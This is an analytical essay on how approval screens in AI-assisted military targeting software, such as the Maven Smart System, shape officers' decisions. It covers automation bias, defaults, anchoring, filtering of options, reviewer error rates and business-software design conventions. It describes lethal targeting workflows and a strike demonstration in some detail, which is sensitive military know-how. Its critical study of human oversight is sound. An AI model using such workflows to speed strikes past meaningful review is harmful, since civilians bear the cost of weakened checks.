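# How Approval Interfaces Affect Military Targeting Decisions

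## How a strike is approved on a screen

An approval interface is the part of a targeting program where a person accepts, rejects or changes a proposed target or strike. It can be as plain as a button under an aerial photograph, or it can be a record that six people open in turn, each filling in a box of their own. Armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades. What has changed is how much of the work software finishes before a person looks: it can search the imagery, find an object, rank it against other objects and propose a weapon. The US military does much of this in the Maven Smart System, its main AI-assisted intelligence and targeting software, which the company Palantir largely built. Israel has used the systems Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine draws recommendations from Delta and similar programs, according to Kahn, Horowitz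 and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Programs like these are decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an option that a person may accept or reject. They have what the military calls a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any use of force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. The Pentagon's current policy keeps this definition from 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). States have not agreed on an international definition, and people routinely confuse the categories between these two. But the classification is fairly settled for a system that shows a target on a screen and waits for approval. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a system which detects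 a target by machine learning and leaves the operator to decide on engagement is "not autonomous per se". Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines decision support as having a human in the loop.

Defining a system as having a human in the loop is a weak guarantee, since someone who approves everything at a glance is still formally in the loop. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI decision-support tools can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, while people still describe them as mere aids. If Dorsey and Bo are right, the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends a good deal on what the person at the approval interface does.

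### One truck, from detection to assessment

US doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. This section follows a hypothetical target through that cycle. A long truck is parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town, and image-recognition software marks it as a mobile rocket launcher. The roles described below come mostly from US Air Force documents, and other forces divide the work differently. The screens are a composite.

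At the detection stage, an imagery analyst sees a box drawn around a truck, with a label and perhaps a confidence score. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes an example of output that gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank, then advises striking it with long-range artillery. The description and the recommendation can therefore arrive together. The analyst can relabel the truck, discard it, ask for another look from a drone, or pass it on, but cannot easily notice a second truck that the software failed to mark.

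To nominate the truck as a target, a targeting analyst, or "targeteer", opens a record and enters where the truck is, what it does, and why hitting it would serve the commander's objectives. The last entry is important because, under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a potential target matters only for the enemy actions it makes possible. The analyst can rewrite any field or decline to forward the record. If software has already filled in the fields, the analyst is editing a case for a strike rather than working one out, which is a different mental task. Nominated targets then go onto a list, which a board of officers can reorder or shorten.

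Reviewers check whether the truck is a launcher and whether its recorded location is correct. Certified analysts use designated software to measure exact coordinates from imagery. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), analysts at the flying unit check the geospatial data again when they receive the target. They can correct a coordinate or send the record back. The identification is harder to check, because a reviewer who opens the same image with the same label gets no new information. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) publicized a Pentagon manual on target development, which contains a warning that careless work at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions".

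**Legal and collateral-damage review.** A trained analyst estimates the harm that a given weapon would do to civilians and buildings near the truck. The screen might show a map with a circle on it, with the warehouse inside the circle and two houses on its edge. The analyst can change the aimpoint, weapon or hour of the strike and run the estimate again. A judge advocate, who is a military lawyer, reviews the same record and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. This advice can stop a strike in practice, but the commander makes the decision. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace human judgement about whether an object is a lawful target or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

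**Weapon pairing.** Analysts match the truck to a munition and an aircraft. Unit-level analysts may adjust headquarters' pairing to suit the aircraft they have. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, they must then send the change to the target engagement authority, the person with the power to approve the strike, for validation before the mission. This rule is sensible because the collateral estimate depended on the old weapon. The steps are therefore less separate than a row of tabs on a screen makes them look.

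The target engagement authority sees a summary with a picture, label, coordinates, collateral damage estimate, weapon and legal advice. This officer can approve, reject or hold the target, or ask for changes, but usually sees less of the raw material than anyone earlier in the chain. Sensitive targets go to a higher authority. Doctrine classes a target as sensitive when the expected harm or the political consequences exceed thresholds set at national level.

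Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study on which the ICRC comments, warns that when one program merges analyses that different people used to perform, the person's role may shrink to "either approving or negating a proposed plan". The officer then has to judge only whether to rely on the system, instead of answering each question about the truck. That judgment gets harder with each step the program takes over, and even a conscientious officer might have no way to make it reliably.

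**Execution and assessment.** Aircrew receive a target folder and then a live sensor picture, which may contradict the folder by showing, for example, a child by the warehouse door. They can break off the attack. Afterwards, analysts watch the weapon's video to make a first damage assessment, in which they can record a hit or recommend a second strike. Their reports inform the next round of objectives. The video can show that the bomb hit a truck, but it may well not show whether the truck was a launcher. If nobody investigates that later, the people who approved the strike never learn whether their decision was sound.

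### Planned and time-sensitive strikes

That sequence requires time. Doctrine calls targeting deliberate when there is enough time to put a target into a plan or an air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find too late for that. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and staff may find a building too late to schedule a strike on it, so U.S. Air Force doctrine warns against equating deliberate and dynamic targeting with fixed and moving targets. A further category, time-sensitive targets, covers those that a commander has validated as needing an immediate response because they are fleeting or dangerous. Planners may still prepare for these in advance, as with a bridge that must be destroyed at a chosen moment.

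In dynamic targeting, staff work through shorter steps, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) lists as find, fix, track, target and engage. If the truck starts raising launch tubes, the imagery analyst, the lawyer, the weapons specialist and the engagement authority may all be watching the same video feed, and checks that took two days now take minutes. The same legal duties apply, but nobody gets the chance to review the record afresh after someone else has finished with it. The U.S. Air Force revised its doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the summary in its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision describes dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm.

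The joint manual above it has changed too. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post relaying a June 2026 Bloomberg report, reports that the Pentagon approved a new text in April without releasing it. On the blog's reading, the commander no longer approves each engagement in advance but supervises recommendations and can veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so. This second-hand account of an unpublished document deserves caution. It is also hard to reconcile with a defence official's statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If an officer does nothing, a strike goes ahead under a veto arrangement but not under one that requires approval.

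### Names for the errors

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on a machine's wrong advice. Suppose the truck is a grain lorry with a ladder on its roof, but the software labels it a launcher and the officer approves the strike, although the ladder is plain in the picture. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. This would happen if the software was meant to flag clinics within the blast area, but one was missing from its database and the officer took the absence of an alert as proof that the area was clear. Good software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more such errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

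Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, the software might correctly label a truck a civilian fuel tanker, but the officer remembers last week's false alarm, decides that the program is useless on trucks, and approves a strike that kills the driver. Distrust of the machine can therefore kill civilians, although people sometimes treat it as a cautious error that leads to a missed target at worst.

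Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, and it can occur without any software. For example, an analyst who is sure that the enemy hides launchers at a warehouse asks for footage of truck tracks leading to it, but not for footage from the week when the same truck delivered flour. Confirmation bias and automation bias can compound each other. The ICRC observes that over-trust in a system's output is a particular risk when the output fits what the user expected. An officer who agrees too readily with the software may be deferring to it or may already have held the same view. These are hard to distinguish from outside, but they would need different remedies.

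Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as distinct, but they write that high automation bias implies low aversion, while an absence of bias does not imply aversion. That seems right for someone's general attitude to one system, but less clearly right for errors counted case by case. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound and 10 are mistakes, and an officer who cannot tell them apart approves 80. On average, the officer approves 8 of the 10 mistakes and rejects 18 of the 90 sound strikes. The same officer makes both kinds of error, even though approving 80% when 90% are sound looks, if anything, a little sceptical. An officer may also trust the program's identifications too much and its collateral estimates too little.

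The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Designers who pursue it often add friction, meaning a step, delay or question that makes an action on a screen take more effort. A cognitive forcing function is a more targeted feature that makes users think for themselves before or while they see the machine's advice. For example, the interface could make the imagery analyst write down what the truck is before the label appears.

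### What the rules ask of the approver and the screen

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the central legal duty. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must also choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf considers the verification rule likely to be customary law, which would bind even states that have not ratified the protocol and would also apply in civil wars.

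Wolf's analysis spreads the duty over several stages. Someone decides that enemy launchers are lawful targets, someone chooses to sort vehicles by software rather than by sending soldiers, and someone picks the features, such as length or heat, that count as launcher-like. Then someone classifies a particular truck and locates it. The approver becomes involved only at the end. If the features were badly chosen, even a careful approver cannot fix them and may have no way to find out. Still, the approver cannot use the software as an excuse. The ICRC thinks that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. It wants the screen to give users information they can understand and challenge, a way to check it against another source, and enough time to deliberate.

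US policy sets requirements for the interface, at least for weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to interpretation and does not require a person to approve each strike.

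The version in force appears to be the one dated 25 January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement seems to have been made public by early December.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but it does not clearly cover software that only recommends targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already govern the screen on which the officer approved the truck.

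Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts that mention automation bias. The first is the 2023 Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which is non-binding and had been endorsed by nearly 60 countries by October 2024. In it, states say they should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went a little further in its provisional text of May 2025, calling for measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Those measures could include the design of the interface as well as training, which is the declaration's remedy. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion, so a military could satisfy both by teaching its officers to suspect every output, and make more errors of the fuel-tanker kind as a result.

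None of these rules includes a way to measure how well a person reviewed a target. An audit of the truck strike could show that an authorised officer approved it at 14:02, that every field was complete, that a lawyer had signed and that the officer had passed the training course. It could show all this even if the officer never looked at the picture. To find out whether people catch wrong labels, someone has to show them labels known to be wrong and count how many they catch.

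## How the layout of a screen can change a decision

Counting the wrong labels that people catch would show whether a screen works, but not why. Engineers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which people often lump together as "over-trust". It is useful to separate them because each has its own causal steps and remedy, and an experiment could refute one without refuting the others. For example, software might label a grain lorry as a rocket launcher. One officer might approve the strike because the screen never displayed last week's footage of the lorry carrying grain. Another might approve it because the footage came last and no longer seemed to matter. Training in scepticism might help the second officer, but not the first, who never saw the footage.

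### How much the machine does before a person acts

Software can list several possible targets and leave the choice to an officer, or it can propose just one. It can prepare the whole attack and carry it out once the officer consents, or announce the attack and carry it out unless the officer objects in time. Engineers call these levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out what became the standard version, in which designers pick a level separately for each stage of a task. A program might therefore do all of the searching but leave the choice of target entirely to the officer.

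On this theory, the level of automation matters because people learn about a case by choosing. An officer who has to pick one vehicle out of five compares them, and may notice that three others carry the same ladder as the supposed launcher. An officer who receives a single proposal can approve it without comparing it to anything, and one who holds only a veto can let the software's choice stand without looking at it. So the higher the level, the less the officer knows about the case when the software gets it wrong. A veto may also leave little time to look. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that operators of the US Patriot missile system in Iraq had ten seconds to overrule the computer's solution.

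Much of the evidence for this comes from a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In targeting, that is roughly the difference between drawing a box around a truck and proposing to strike it.

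The theory would be in doubt if people caught the machine's errors equally often at every level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance during failures, and their awareness of the situation rose with it. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant had failed while the software guiding the crew kept working, so better software would help. That reply seems right, and it matters for targeting, where the concern is that the software itself will give a wrong label. But the 18 experiments included few professional operators, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for complex real work.

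A lower level does not guarantee independent judgement either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which people saw an AI model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People were much more accurate than they were unaided when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. In those cases, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

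A system is not always used at the level of automation its manual describes. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only. Cummings worries that, without any change to the software, overworked staff who have seen it make many accurate recommendations could come to treat its output as the decision.

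### Defaults and anchors

A default is whatever happens, or whatever takes the least effort, when the user makes no special choice. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, points out that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, approval becomes the default. The extra clicks deter people with a faint doubt, such as an officer who thinks the launch tubes look a bit thin, but may not deter someone who is sure the label is wrong. To test this, a designer could make questioning as easy as approving and see whether people stop more wrong labels. If they don't, the extra clicks were not the problem. The designer would also have to count the correctly labeled targets that people now question, because making it easier to object also lets through unfounded doubts.

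Anchoring happens when a number someone has seen pulls their later estimate towards it. The officer sees "85%" beside the truck, starts from 85 when judging how likely it is to be a launcher, and adjusts too little for the ladder. In a fair test, experimenters would assign scores at random to the same pictures. It is sensible to follow an informative score, so only random scores can separate anchoring from good use of evidence. If judgements did not move with the random scores, anchoring would be the wrong explanation.

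*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity. The paper also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. An anchor that is strong in a one-hour experiment may therefore weaken over a year of use, but people who return to old habits have not necessarily learned when the tool is wrong.

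Talbert proposes hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. But the design still shows the recommendation first, so an analyst who has read the label "mobile rocket launcher" would still be anchored by it.

### The order in which evidence appears

Suppose the officer has two independent pieces of evidence about the truck. The label multiplies the odds that it is a launcher by four, and the footage of grain deliveries divides them by four. The order does not change the result, so a consistent officer should reach the same judgement whichever comes first, and any difference must come from the presentation.

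The usual explanation for how layout can change a decision is that an officer who reads the label first sees the truck as a suspected launcher and interprets ambiguous details to fit. The sacks could be camouflage, and the regular trips could be supply runs. The officer may also stop reading before reaching the footage, particularly if it is behind a tab. Cummings compares automation bias to the primacy effect, the tendency to remember best the salient cues that one sees first. Even when a screen displays everything at once, people probably look at the bright box before the small print.

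This account would be wrong if officers who received the same file in opposite orders approved the same strikes. It would also be wrong if the last item carried the most weight, which is possible because the footage comes last and is freshest in memory when the officer decides. In that case, a designer who put the contrary evidence first to give it a fair hearing could weaken it.

### The triage trap

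Software can also remove options before anyone sees them, which Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls the "triage trap". The program searches thousands of images, ranks what it finds and passes on whatever lies above a cut-off. The commander sees one building in a bright box and decides whether to strike it. Other buildings, other readings of the same building and the option of waiting may never appear on the screen. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Talbert classes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft as automation bias because the contrary cues were visible.

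Scepticism and extra time do not help an officer who has nothing to compare, so Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must display competing hypotheses, alternative targets or the uncertainty in its output, even if that slows the decision.

Talbert offers a training exercise as an illustration, though not as proof. An AI system monitored hotel cameras and ranked their feeds. When a role-player lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit, the system moved that camera's feed down its ranking. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The exercise also shows that an analyst can still find what the system has ranked low if the footage is kept.

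Staff officers filtered options for commanders long before software did, and no commander can look at ten thousand images. The existence of a filter is therefore little evidence that the software changes commanders' decisions. A useful test would give one group of commanders the filtered list and another group the same list plus a sample of the discarded candidates. If both groups chose the same targets, the filter removed nothing that mattered to them. The test requires a record of what the software discarded, which an ordinary approval log would not contain.

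### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that a weapons interface can become a "moral buffer", a layer that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. Distance hides the victim, and software that acts with little explanation begins to look like an agent, as when airline pilots ask of their autopilot, "What is it doing?" Responsibility then seems to pass to the computer, and an officer who feels less responsible takes less care.

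Cummings cites evidence for parts of this chain. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner, 70% refused when they could see the learner and 35% refused when the learner was out of contact. In a separate study, 29 computer science undergraduates tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer error. In flight simulations, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of omission and commission. Each experiment tested a different step, and none involved approving a strike. Cummings also objects to a mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, arguing that it makes planning deaths feel like a game. The objection is reasonable as a matter of taste, but Cummings reports no test of whether the dog changed any decision.

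The best evidence against the moral buffer comes from drone crews, who kill through a screen from thousands of miles away. Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown armed drones, interviewed 111 crew members who had killed this way. They were mentally engaged in combat, and killing affected them. None thought the work was comparable to a video game. About 4% had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those tried to hide it from their superiors. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with the British Reaper drone community and finds that physical distance no longer meant detachment. Crews were farther from their targets than ever before but saw them about as closely as airmen did in the First World War. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, cites preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes suffer more moral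 distress and burnout than those who only watch.

In Campo's interviews, neither high-definition video nor a long period of tracking the target made an appreciable difference to how crews responded to killing. The interviews therefore give little support to one possible defence of Cummings, which is that these crews watch live video, while a target engagement authority may see a still picture and a summary. That defence draws on Blair and House, two researchers quoted by Lee, who hold that attachment to a target depends on the sharpness of the sensor and the time spent watching, not on distance. If they are right, a row in a queue of targets could still act as a buffer where a video feed does not.

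Campo and Lee measured feelings, but the moral buffer is supposed to change decisions. A person can be distressed by a strike and still have approved it without checking the label. To test whether the buffer changes decisions, an experiment would need to hold the evidence about a target constant, vary how vividly the screen presents the people there, and count wrong approvals. If vividness made no difference to the count, the buffer might still be a serious moral problem, but it would not explain why people review targets badly.

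### A thousand recommendations

A reviewer who approves every strike can score higher on accuracy than one who catches errors. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes and 950 are correct. A reviewer who approves them all is right 95% of the time but stops none of the errors. A second reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 4% of the correct recommendations. This reviewer stops 25 bad strikes but also rejects 38 correct ones, and so is right 93.7% of the time.

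Real reviewers can do worse than the second reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Judging a lesson is very different from judging a truck, but the table shows the results those rates would give here, and the results for a reviewer who rejects 63 recommendations at random.

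| Reviewer | Strikes approved | Bad strikes stopped | Good strikes lost | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Catches half, wrongly rejects 4% | 937 | 25 | 38 | 937 |
| Rejects 63 at random | 937 | about 3 | about 60 | about 893 |
| Error rates from *EduPanel* | 883 | 22 | 95 | 877 |
| Makes no mistakes | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of good or bad review. The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, although one examines the targets and the other in effect approves them at random. The flawless reviewer approves more than either, and if the software had made no errors, approving everything would have been correct.

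A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely cause, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

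The second reviewer loses 38 good strikes to stop 25 bad ones, which is better than the first reviewer's result only if a wrong strike is more than about one and a half times as bad as a lost one. Most people would surely say it is when the wrong strike kills a family, but they might agree less readily when the lost strike leaves a launcher free to fire on a town. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that institutions should settle this trade-off in advance instead of leaving it to an operator under pressure. Santoro also considers last-minute human override the least reliable safeguard, since the operator often has no more information than the system does. This criticism is fair when the screen shows only the label and the picture the software derived it from, but it is weaker when the officer can open a second source.

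### Why a better system can be harder to check

If the software improves so that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the second reviewer's skill stays the same, the reviewer now stops 5 bad strikes and about 40 good ones. The share of the reviewer's objections that are right falls from two in five to one in nine. Colleagues will notice how often the objections are mistaken. The reviewer may notice too, and start to ignore faint doubts, including some of the five that were justified.

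People also tend to miss rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which undergraduates sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven people increased the miss rate, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

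One person's objection can stop a strike, so a targeting staff does not work by majority vote. If three reviewers each missed 51.1% of the errors independently, only about 13% of the errors would get past all three. But the reviewers look at the same picture under the same label, so they will tend to miss the same errors.

People also have less reason to check an AI system's output when the system is rarely wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a person who can accept the output or work to check it. The system errs with probability *p*, and a person who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final result is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), so effort can change the result only in the fraction *p* of cases. If the person earns a fixed reward for each correct result, then making *p* ten times smaller means the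 reward must be ten times larger to get the same effort. The paper proves that more elaborate schemes have the same problem if they pay only for accuracy, because the necessary payment grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Its solution is to plant known errors among the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them, so that the reward depends on how often someone plants an error.

Officers do not earn a fee per target, so the model applies to them only if their attention responds to some other reward, such as reputation or time saved. The idea has some experimental support. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them better algorithmic advice than others. Those with the better advice assessed the applications less accurately.

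A long queue can lead even a perfectly rational reviewer to approve more drafts unread. In the formal model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the reviewer does best to put no effort into a draft unless its apparent risk of error passes a threshold. When the number of risky drafts rises, the reviewer's time becomes scarcer and the threshold goes up, so the reviewer approves more drafts of middling risk without reading them.

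For a given number of strikes, the better software is still safer. Even with no review, it would cause 10 bad strikes per thousand, against 25 from the older software with the careful reviewer. But the total number of bad strikes could rise if commanders respond to the improvement by approving many more strikes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a review agency: if applications triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half.

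### Where theory runs out

Countering one mechanism can strengthen another. Displaying more alternatives could reduce the triage trap, but it gives the officer more to read in the same time, which makes the one-click default more tempting. Adding people involves a similar trade-off. Talbert wants different people to find the target and authorise the strike, so that someone judges it afresh. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in the decision, because responsibility weakens when a group shares it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes which effect is larger.

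Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. A confidence score of 60% might make an officer look more closely at the truck, or reject a real launcher without looking. A long run of correct recommendations gives people a reason to stop checking, but it can also make the first mistake so memorable that they reject the next ten sound recommendations.

Small differences in the size of a screen's effects matter too. If a redesign raises the second reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 60% and wrongful rejections from 4% to 5%, the reviewer stops 5 more bad strikes per thousand recommendations in the original example, but also rejects 9 or 10 more good ones. If wrongful rejections stay at 4%, the reviewer still stops 5 more bad strikes and rejects no additional good ones. No theory of defaults, anchors or moral distance predicts which of these results a new screen would produce.

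## Business software conventions in targeting tools

Theory doesn't settle how a particular screen will affect an officer's judgement, so this section examines a real one, the Maven Smart System. It looks a lot like the software that offices use to track sales or repair jobs. Much of the system is classified, but the Pentagon has demonstrated it in public, Palantir has published a product document for similar software, and outside researchers have watched soldiers use Maven in exercises.

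### What a Maven user sees

Most of the screen is a map. Users turn layers of information on and off, as in a consumer mapping program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target it finds in satellite or drone video, and an analyst can check the label.

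Targets then go onto a board, which Palantir's product document *Target Workbench* (2023) describes as a "Kanban board-like interface". Each target is a card that moves through columns representing stages of work. Staff can attach photographs and documents to the card, and a log records every change. The customer names the columns and decides which approvals a sensitive target needs and who can see what. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst would see only the columns for targets under investigation and targets sent for approval. This restriction protects secrets, but it could also prevent the analyst who labelled a truck as a launcher from seeing what happened to it.

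Maven also ranks weapons for each target and has a chat assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Staff can upload documents for it to analyse or ask it about the battlefield in plain English. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Anthropic's model Claude has powered the assistant, though in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude.

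### The March 2026 demonstration

The best public view of these parts working together comes from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference. DVIDS's *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026), the military's record of the video, dates it to 13 March, while Klare gives 12 March. About two of the talk's roughly ten minutes covered Maven. Readers can follow the clicks in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a web page with screenshots and a transcript.

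*Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a Business Insider report reposted by Awesome Capital, describes a screen that first showed a satellite map of Woody Island, a Chinese-held island in the South China Sea, overlaid with range rings and threat zones. The screen then showed drone video in which software had drawn boxes around vehicles, and Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. He described the procedure as "Left click, right click, left click." Right-clicking a detected vehicle opened a menu with the option "Nominate to board".

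The vehicle now appeared as a card on a board with seven columns: deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA (battle damage assessment) and complete. Stanley explained that each column stood for a different kind of decision.

The next step was choosing a weapon. The software ranked the available forces by criteria that the user could weight: time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and something labelled "AGM Match". AGM probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a table in which a commander sets out how to attack each type of target. The top match was a Stryker, an armoured vehicle, carrying a heavy machine gun, with a time to target of 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After the user accepted the match and the plan of attack, combat footage of a strike played. A final panel showed the target as more than 95% destroyed and gave the same figure for "no collateral damage".

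These scenes probably came from different places, since a US Army vehicle could hardly be four minutes from a target on Woody Island. Combining scenes this way is normal in a product demonstration, but the two minutes therefore show the order of the steps, not how long a real strike takes.

### What the demonstration left out

Nobody in the demonstration asked whether the car was a lawful target, and no lawyer looked at the card. The only figure for harm to bystanders appeared after the strike.

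Real users take some of the steps missing from the demonstration. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The soldiers practised filtering possible targets down to the lawful ones, and the software passed strike requests up the chain of command for approval. Target Workbench can also check a target against a no-strike list, which names places that forces should not attack, and can warn users when the intelligence on it is getting old. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about what Maven lacks, and better evidence of what the Pentagon and Palantir thought would impress an audience.

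The customer sets the approvals, so the product document does not specify how much review a target gets. It does not mention legal review. A unit could add a column for legal review, where a card would wait until a lawyer moved it on, but nothing in the public material suggests that the software requires this column.

Stanley also never rejected a target, and none of the seven columns was for rejected targets, though Maven may well handle them elsewhere. Talbert's worry about defaults therefore remains unresolved, because Stanley showed that nominating a car takes few clicks without showing how many it takes to object to the nomination.

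### Where the conventions come from

Palantir sells the same underlying software to companies and governments. *Concept-Centric Software Development* (Wilczynski, Gregoire-Wright and Jackson, 2023) describes the ideas behind the company's design process. One is familiarity, the principle that a program should reuse concepts people know from other programs wherever possible. This is sensible because a new soldier who has used a map on a phone will learn Maven's map faster, but the soldier may also use Maven with habits formed on the phone.

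Appelo loosely translates Kanban as "show the flow" in *Kanban Must Evolve in the Age of AI*. A team that uses the method shows its work as cards on a board, limits the number of jobs in progress and tries to keep them moving. This suits people who fix software faults, because nearly every card should reach the last column, and a card that sits still usually means trouble. Neither is true of targets. Many proposed targets should never reach the last column, and a card that looks delayed on the board may be sitting still because a lawyer is doing the job properly.

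Kanban's limit on jobs in progress could help reviewers more than its other features. If a unit allowed only ten cards in the review column, analysts could not send an eleventh until someone had dealt with one. Neither Palantir's document nor the demonstration mentions such a limit. The limit could also backfire if analysts with targets to add pressed reviewers to clear space.

Delivery companies rank vehicles to save dispatchers from searching, and a dispatcher who accepts a poor suggestion loses a few minutes. The weapon ranking in Stanley's demonstration showed five criteria, none of which measured expected harm to civilians, although a machine gun and a missile would endanger different people around a parked car. The attack guidance matrix might exclude some weapons because of the danger to civilians, and a separate estimate of collateral damage might rule out the top-ranked weapon. But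 an officer who sees that estimate after the ranking already has a weapon in mind.

Companies use chat assistants to spare staff from reading long documents. An office worker who finds that a summary left something out can go back to the document and fix the mistake, but a targeting officer whose summary of a truck's movements leaves out its grain deliveries may find out only after the strike.

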